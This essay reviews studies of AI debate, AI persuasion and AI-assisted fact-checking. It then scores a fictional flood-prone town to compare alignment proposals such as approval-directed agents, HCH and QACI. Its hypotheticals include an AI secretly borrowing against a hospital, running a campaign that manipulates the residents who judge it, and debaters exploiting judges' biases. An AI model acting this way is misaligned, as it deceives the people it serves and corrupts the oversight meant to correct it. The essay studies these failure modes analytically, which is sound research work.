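Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which had the story's text, each argued for a different answer over three rounds, in turns of at most 150 words. They could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched it. For comparison, people also judged a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time.

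People chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single adviser, and 60% without help. Asking the debaters questions did not change accuracy. When language models judged instead of people, accuracy in the same three conditions was 76%, 54% and 48%.

A single adviser can be persuasive without being useful. Let t be the share of raters who end up with its answer when it is right, and f the share who do so when it is wrong. If it is right half the time,

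accuracy = ½ + (t − f) / 2.

An adviser that convinces everybody of everything has t = f = 1, so its raters do no better than chance. Khan and colleagues made AIs more persuasive, for example by picking the best of several draft arguments. With single advisers, this moved results toward that extreme, making AI raters less accurate, but with debaters it made them more accurate. In a debate between two copies of a model, accuracy is how often the side with the right answer wins, so that side had an advantage here.

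The marked quotations were probably important. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could have invented a different story and the raters couldn't have known. The raters also had no particular reason to want one answer to be true.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose 68 raters who had convictions about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. The raters judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, after hearing from two AI debaters or one AI adviser. The AIs had access to relevant sources and cited them.

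Mainstream raters and sceptics both gained about 7 percentage points from debate. Rahman and colleagues emphasise a larger benefit for mainstream raters, 15.2 points against 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures compare debate with the single adviser. They differ mainly because the single adviser lowered mainstream raters' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, while sceptics' accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. The 4.7-point gap among sceptics could be due to chance. Across both groups, the published counts imply that raters ended up with the single adviser's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong.

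Debate was better at protecting correct beliefs than at correcting firmly held mistakes. Among raters who started out confident and right, 13% gave up their answer after a debate, compared with 27% after a single adviser. Among those who started out confident and wrong, 33% changed their answer after a debate and 42% after a single adviser, though that difference could be due to chance.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 human raters across five experiments. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and the debaters had no hidden text to quote. About half the raters began with a false general belief about the topic.

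| Experiment | Accuracy without help → after debate | Accuracy without help → after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Accuracy in the last row started at 41.3%, which is worse than guessing, so part of the 16-point gain could come from raters who dropped a wrong hunch and then guessed. When groups of raters discussed the question after a debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62%. Counting votes weighted by confidence, without discussion, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

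Debate doesn't always help judges. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a very short debate, showing raters two AI fact-checks that argued for opposite conclusions, with no replies. The raters did no better than people without help. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI raters, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

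The same experiments give some evidence against the claim about lies. On panels of three copies of one model, raters in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong answer 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models. The researchers had told these raters beforehand what to believe, so the result may not apply to people.

A debater can also exploit a judge's cognitive biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human raters sided with the debater that used a cognitive bias in 121 of 196 verdicts. Only 13 of 194 written explanations alluded to a bias, and 8 of those 13 raters still sided with that debater. Raters who decided by looking for inconsistencies sided with it in only 2 of 8 cases. Looking for inconsistencies is therefore a promising habit to teach, though eight cases is a very small sample.

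Training debaters to win could make this worse. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on maths problems but also taught them to exploit the judge.

### What happens when nobody argues back

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much one persuader can change people's views. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI. The conversations lasted about 14 minutes, and participants weren't told which kind of partner they had. A control group talked with an AI about a non-political topic.

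All the human persuaders except the randomly recruited workers could win prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and researched them in advance. For coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The table gives effects in points on the 100-point scale.

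| Human persuaders | Effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

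The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Those claims didn't have to be accurate to persuade people. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones (R² of 0.89 against 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. These are correlations, since the researchers didn't assign some AIs to lie, but they suggest that people can't rely on noticing false claims during a conversation. If Nora spent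 two minutes checking each of 37 claims from a 14-minute conversation, she would need over an hour.

Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A deliberator could therefore wait before giving a verdict, but waiting won't help if she has already chosen a delegate or approved an irreversible action.

An opponent might also limit the AI's influence. *This House Debates AI* reports that an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, won only 51.2% of 100 formal debates against experienced human debaters. The model was weaker than the ones Hackenburg and colleagues tested, so the format may not explain the difference. Two AI advisers would at least be equally fast, though Nora might then have twice as many claims to check.

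An adviser that can predict the judge's verdicts has a great deal of information about her, which may give it another advantage. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, GPT-4 received basic personal details about its opponents and was more persuasive than they were in 64.4% of the pairs where the two sides were not equally persuasive.

Experience with an adviser doesn't necessarily teach people when to distrust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people hold five conversations with an AI about science, logic and probability. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a consistently right adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people followed the wrong adviser at least as readily. The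 hindsight ratings in RLHS helped for a similar reason, because customers found out what they had bought.

True answers had an advantage only when participants were already confident in their own position. This is a problem for deliberators, who most need advice when they are unsure. People also trusted AI advisers more than human ones, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people are more likely to defer too much to an AI when they believe it knows more than they do.

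### Verdicts without an answer key

The debate experiments with human raters used questions with known answers. Suppose Nora's advisers agree about the leaking pipes, the cost of the dam and the number of animals in the valley, and disagree only about how much those animals matter compared with cheap water. One adviser will still win, but there is no known answer to check the verdict against.

This question may have a right answer, and that answer may be easier to defend than a wrong one. But the experiments give little reason to count on that, because Khan and colleagues' truthful debaters could support their answers with sentences from a story, and there is no such text to establish the value of a bat.

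*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested debates on subjective questions and found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. If Nora's advisers are copies of one model that cares little about wild animals, the side arguing for flooding starts with an advantage, and running the debate again won't remove it. The models also tended to prefer positions that suited the judge's persona, and when they spoke in turn, the second speaker had an advantage.

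Researchers could test whether a verdict changes when the AI advisers speak in a different order, when they come from different developers, or when the judges have not heard from them for six months. A verdict that depends on speaking order is a poor basis for an AI's goal, but even a stable verdict may be wrong, since everyone involved can share a prejudice.

Some of the gains in accuracy should carry over to moral questions, because many moral disagreements rest partly on factual mistakes. If Nora favours the reservoir only because she wrongly believes the pipes are sound, a good debate can correct that belief and change her verdict without changing her values.

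If only factual accuracy mattered, Nora should probably let the AI decide the verdict. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85% of questions correctly before hearing any debate, while Carro and colleagues' human raters, given questions from the same set, got 58% right after hearing one. Jain and colleagues reply that people are, by definition, more accurate than AI about human preferences. That is more convincing for what Nora wants today than for what she would want after years of thought, which an AI might predict better than she can. But when an AI predicts her verdict, it can be wrong, and she can sometimes correct it. Her disagreement would no longer count as evidence of a mistake if the AI's own verdict defined the goal.

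### Keeping the help to checkable facts

The AI can leave the decision to Nora by supplying only facts that she can check. Jain and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. Their raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. On the 280 sentences about which the AI fact-checker was least sure, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for raters who saw only the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected.

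The quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own conclusion was correct, and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was correct, but misled people when it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly found that seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but brought no clear gain when it was wrong.

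Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, also found that telling a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to spread conspiracy theories. So a rule that limits an adviser to facts can help even when the adviser is trying to mislead.

However, Jain and colleagues' raters gained nothing from search results without the selected quotations, so the selection was the useful part of the help. It is fairly clear which quotations are relevant to whether a sentence is accurate, but choosing the facts relevant to whether to flood a valley is partly a judgment about what matters. An adviser that never mentions the bats has treated them as unimportant, even if everything it says is true.

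Suppose Nora would give weights of 30, 20 and 10 to three facts in favour of flooding a valley, and 35, 25 and 20 to three facts against it. If she hears all six, the total is 60 − 80 = −20, and she keeps the valley. If the adviser mentions every fact in favour but only the weakest one against, the total is 60 − 20 = 40, and she floods the valley, even if she checks each statement and finds no error.

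Psychologists call it paltering when someone uses true statements to create a false impression. *JANUS* (2026), which studies how language models can distort true information, cites research showing that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers also affect how people interpret them. For example, "the dam would displace 31 people" and "the dam would displace a few families" may both be true, but people would weigh them differently.

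The AI can also influence a verdict through its choice of questions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an item that three unaided raters answered correctly. Three other raters first saw the AI break the problem into smaller questions and answer them. One of those questions was which option was better overall, and the AI answered it wrongly with 80% confidence. All three raters chose the AI's option, though they took longer than the unaided raters typically did. This is one of the most extreme cases in the experiment, but it shows how easily a list of supporting questions can include the one the raters are supposed to decide.

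A list of questions fixed in advance by people, like the ones ARC's owner asks about each possible delegate, gives the AI less room to select what judges see. Practice may help too. Jain and colleagues found that the accuracy of unaided raters from the same pool rose from 75.1% to 82.7% over the whole set of sentences between two rounds. By the later round, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate. But Nora won't learn from either remedy about a consideration that nobody has thought to put on the list.

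Debate is useful here because an opposing adviser has a reason to mention facts that the first one left out, but only if those facts help its own side. Suppose one adviser must defend flooding the northern valley and the other the southern one. Neither gains by telling Nora that the town could repair its pipes and flood nothing. If the AI also chose which two options to debate, it excluded the repair before the debate began.

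## One decision judged under each design

The designs are easiest to compare on a single decision with a fixed list of options. The decision and scores below are fictional and only illustrate how each design turns judgments into a choice.

An AI runs the public works of a town of 4,000 people. The river floods the low streets about one winter in three, and the town has no flood wall. The AI can do one of three things:

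- A: publish a plan for a wall and wait for the residents' consent, which takes about a year.
- B: secretly borrow against the town's hospital and build the wall at once, which takes three weeks.
- C: run a campaign that leaves residents content without a wall.

| What people judge, and what they know | A | B | C | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole histories, with full facts | 70 | 80 | 20 | B |
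| Whole histories, from public records only | 70 | 80 | 95 | C |
| Actions, with ordinary foresight | 85 | 30 | 40 | A |
| Delegates judging their own worlds | 70 | 60 | 95 | C |
| Delegates judging worlds they do not live in | 75 | 65 | 15 | A |
| Actions, after a reliable forecast of a flood within a month | 40 | 60 | 20 | B |

The town, the river and the options are the same throughout, and the AI still ends up choosing each option twice.

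### Scoring the whole history

Assume for now that each option leads to one history, and that the river will flood in 30 days. In A, the flood ruins sixty homes while residents are still discussing the plan. They approve the wall a year later. In B, the wall is up before the flood. The AI pays off the loan over six years and then tells the residents about it. In C, the same streets flood every few winters. Damp homes give people lung disease, and some die years early. But the campaign has taught residents to think of high water as part of local life, so they rarely complain or file damage claims.

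Deliberators who know all the facts start from 100 and take 10 points off both A and B for the cost of the wall. A loses another 20 for the ruined homes and ends at 70. B loses another 10 because the AI deceived the town, and ends at 80. C gets 20, because low taxes and cheerful residents partly offset the illness. B scores highest, so the AI borrows against the hospital. This can happen even if the deliberators disapprove of secret loans, as long as they think sixty ruined homes are worse.

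Now the same people score the same histories from public records. The flood claims and the loan are both on record by the end, so A and B keep their scores. The records for C show satisfaction surveys, low tax bills and almost no damage claims, but the lung disease appears only in private medical files. C therefore gets the highest score, 95, without any forged records. C is a mild case of the marketing worlds that *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes. Giving the deliberators the medical files would prevent this result.

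The AI needs the facts too. Suppose the deliberators would know everything, but the AI knows only that a flood has a one in three chance of happening during the year of waiting. A's history is worth 90 without the flood and 70 with it, so A's expected score is ⅔ × 90 + ⅓ × 70 ≈ 83. B's is 80, so the AI chooses A.

### Rating the action

Raters who judge the AI's next action don't know that a flood is 30 days away. They score A at 85, because a year's wait looks fairly safe and they care a lot about consent. They score B at 30, because they can't tell whether the AI will manage to repay the loan, and if it doesn't, the lender could take the only hospital. They think C wastes money and treats residents with contempt, but they score it at 40 because the town could stop a campaign next month. That score is too high, since a successful campaign leaves few people who want to stop it.

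The AI chooses A, and the town gets a history worth 70 when it could have had one worth 80. Arbital's essay on approval-directed agents accepts this kind of loss. No other procedure would produce actions that Hugh rates more highly, but they may still not be optimal. In return, the town avoids C by a wide margin, even though the raters have never seen the medical files.

### Residents as judges

In the chain of delegates, a resident tonight compares three possible versions of herself tomorrow. All three are fed and dry, so she has little reason to prefer one. The scores in the table come from delegates several years along the chain, and the AI has to predict what those delegates would say if it took each action now. *Eliciting latent knowledge* says it is unclear whether this is reasonable to ask of an AI. ARC considers it plausible only because any system that plans far ahead has to consider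 such questions at least implicitly.

If delegates judge their own worlds, A's residents remember the flood and give 70. B's residents give 60, 20 points less than the outside deliberators did, because the residents are the ones the AI deceived. C's residents give 95 because the campaign worked. Honest answers from the AI wouldn't lower that score, because residents who ask whether their kitchens flood would learn that they do but no longer mind.

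With decoupled evaluation, people judge only worlds whose events couldn't have influenced them. Here each world's score is the average of the scores it gets from people in the other two.

| Judges | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of A | – | 75 | 10 |
| Residents of B | 80 | – | 20 |
| Residents of C | 70 | 55 | – |
| Average | 75 | 65 | 15 |

A's residents dislike the secret loan but would have liked to have the wall a year earlier. B's residents know how it feels to learn of such a loan afterwards, so they think well of a town that asked first. C's residents see little use for a wall in either world, and they mark B down further for the debt.

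The outside judges can also ask why C's residents are content. ARC uses the example of a strawberry that an AI made from scratch. It may be unclear whether it counts as a strawberry, but it clearly didn't grow on a strawberry plant. ARC would keep tracing causes back until it reached a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. It may be just as unclear whether C's residents are "really" content, but the AI can truthfully report that it paid for the campaign that made them so.

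A more aggressive campaign might teach C's residents to give a score of 0 to any world with a wall. A's average would fall to 40 and B's to 37.5, but C's would stay at 15, since its own residents don't score it. To win, C would need higher scores from the outsiders. If they saw only the public records and gave it 95, the AI would choose C again.

### A forecast of a flood within a month

Now the people who rate actions receive a reliable forecast of the flood. A falls from 85 to 40 because the flood will come before the year of waiting for consent is over. B rises from 30 to 60 because it is the only option that builds a wall in time, though the raters still object to the secret loan. C falls from 40 to 20 because a campaign to reassure people just before a flood may keep them from moving to safety. The AI now chooses B.

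A less certain forecast might not change the choice. Let q be the probability of a flood this month, and suppose the ratings move in a straight line between the two cases, with q close to 0 in the original one. Then

A = 85 − 45q and B = 30 + 30q.

They are equal when q = 55/75, or about 0.73. Below that, the AI publishes the plan and waits.

The forecast gives the raters a fact that the deliberators with full facts already had, and both groups now choose B, but their scores still differ. Someone scoring a whole history takes 20 points off A for the ruined homes, whether or not anyone saw the flood coming. Someone rating the decision to wait will judge it more harshly if the AI knew about the flood, much as people blame a driver more for a breakdown if he ignored a warning light.

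### What advice and another round could change

An adviser might change the choice by suggesting another option. *In defense of maximization*, another essay on Arbital, proposes that an overseer could moderate an argument between two AI systems with alternative proposals. After the forecast, an adviser arguing against B could ask why the loan has to be secret, and suggest that the AI publish the forecast tonight and let residents vote within a week on borrowing openly. Builders would then finish on day 28, two days before the flood. If the raters gave this plan 80, the AI would choose it over B.

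The same essay suggests having slightly weaker AI systems look for problems in the rating process before anyone relies on it. This matters most for problems that would compromise the process immediately and irreversibly. C would be such a problem if the raters live in the town, because the campaign would change the people who are supposed to judge it.

An adviser could also distort the facts. If the true probability of a flood this month is 60%, A gets 58 and B gets 48. If an adviser says it is 80%, the ratings change to 49 and 54, and the AI secretly takes out the loan. ARC has proposed training an AI critic to point out ways a person's judgment might be wrong. The critic was meant to clean up training data, but it might also catch the exaggerated forecast. ARC admits in a footnote that a sophisticated enough AI might be able to make a person uncertain about anything. In this town, staying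 uncertain for too long would have the same effect as deciding not to build a wall before the flood.

Another round of reflection could help even without new facts. The deliberators who saw only public records might wonder why a town on a flooding river has hardly any damage claims. If they think there is a probability p that the records hide a history worth 20, C's score becomes

95 × (1 − p) + 20p = 95 − 75p.

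This falls below B's 80 once p is above 0.2, so a fairly modest suspicion is enough to make them reject C.

Another round could change how much the deliberators with full facts care about deception. They took 10 points off B for it, and if they took off more than 20, A would win. But more rounds would change little for delegates who judge their own worlds, because C's residents would keep choosing other contented people. ARC's method of going back to an earlier choice works only if somebody in that future is unhappy with how things went.

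### What delay would cost

Christiano gave a reason for imagined reflection when he announced his 2012 proposal in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*. He argued that people who face a possible catastrophe should concentrate on surviving it and leave what philosophy they can to someone with more time. One commenter replied that such an elaborate scheme makes sense only for people who have very little time and enormous computing power, and that anyone else should work out the answer themselves.

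The example of the flood-prone town supports either of them, depending on the forecast. Without the forecast, waiting a year has a one in three chance of losing 20 points, so the expected loss is about 7. B loses 10 points for deceiving people, so it is better to wait for the residents' real consent.

The forecast gives the town 30 days before the flood, and the wall takes 21 days to build. The residents can therefore spend up to nine days in real discussion, though using all nine leaves the builders no margin for error. If the AI waits a tenth day, the flood arrives before the wall is finished. An imagined week of reflection takes only as long as the AI needs to predict its result. But a real vote lets the AI check whether it predicted the residents correctly, so imagined reflection is a poor substitute when there is time for a vote.

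### The five designs on the same decision

The table sets the main proposals against the four choices that every design has to make.

| Design | What people judge | How they learn the facts | Help from AI | Further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 proposal | Everything, in one final number | They simulate possible worlds and look for ours | Any system they build inside the computation | No limit, but they must organise them |
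| Approval-directed agents | The AI's next action | The overseer uses what he knows and may study the AI's reasoning | Advisers that improve along with the overseer | None required, though he may name a better overseer |
| Chain of delegates | About a day, and who judges next | They ask an AI questions they already understand | Truthful answers, and perhaps debates about delegates | Each new delegate begins one |
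| HCH | Whatever question the user asks | They have only their memories and the text of the question | None in the definition; in practice, models stand in for the copies | Questions to further copies, down to a fixed level if the designer sets one |
| QACI | One action, through a scoring function | A formula extracts facts from a model of the universe | Any program the person puts in the formula | The same week again, with no fixed limit |

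The deliberators in Christiano's 2012 design could find out about both the flood and the lung disease by simulating the town. If the AI can predict their scores, it chooses B. In QACI, the person may score each action by the history it leads to. If she does, she gives the same scores of 70, 80 and 20, and the AI again chooses B. The humans in the two designs judge different objects but have access to the same facts.

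That assumes the QACI formula finds the right town. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* expects most other worlds to yield garbage, and enough garbage could outweigh B's 10-point lead over A.

Approval-directed agents also rely on ratings of actions, but the AI chooses A before the forecast and B after it. This difference from QACI comes from the facts available when the actions are rated. If the user asks HCH to rate the three actions, the result also depends on whether the question includes the forecast.

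The chain of delegates gives C or A, depending on who judges. Both groups judge a world and can ask the same honest AI about it. Their choices differ because the campaign has changed what C's residents care about.

With these scores, what the raters judge affects the numbers but not the AI's choice once everyone knows about the flood. It could change the choice if the raters cared more about secrecy. Suppose they took another 25 points off B after the forecast because they think no emergency justifies a secret loan against a hospital. B would fall to 35, and the AI would wait for consent while the river rose. The same raters might still give B's whole history 80, since someone can condemn a decision and still be glad of how it turned out.
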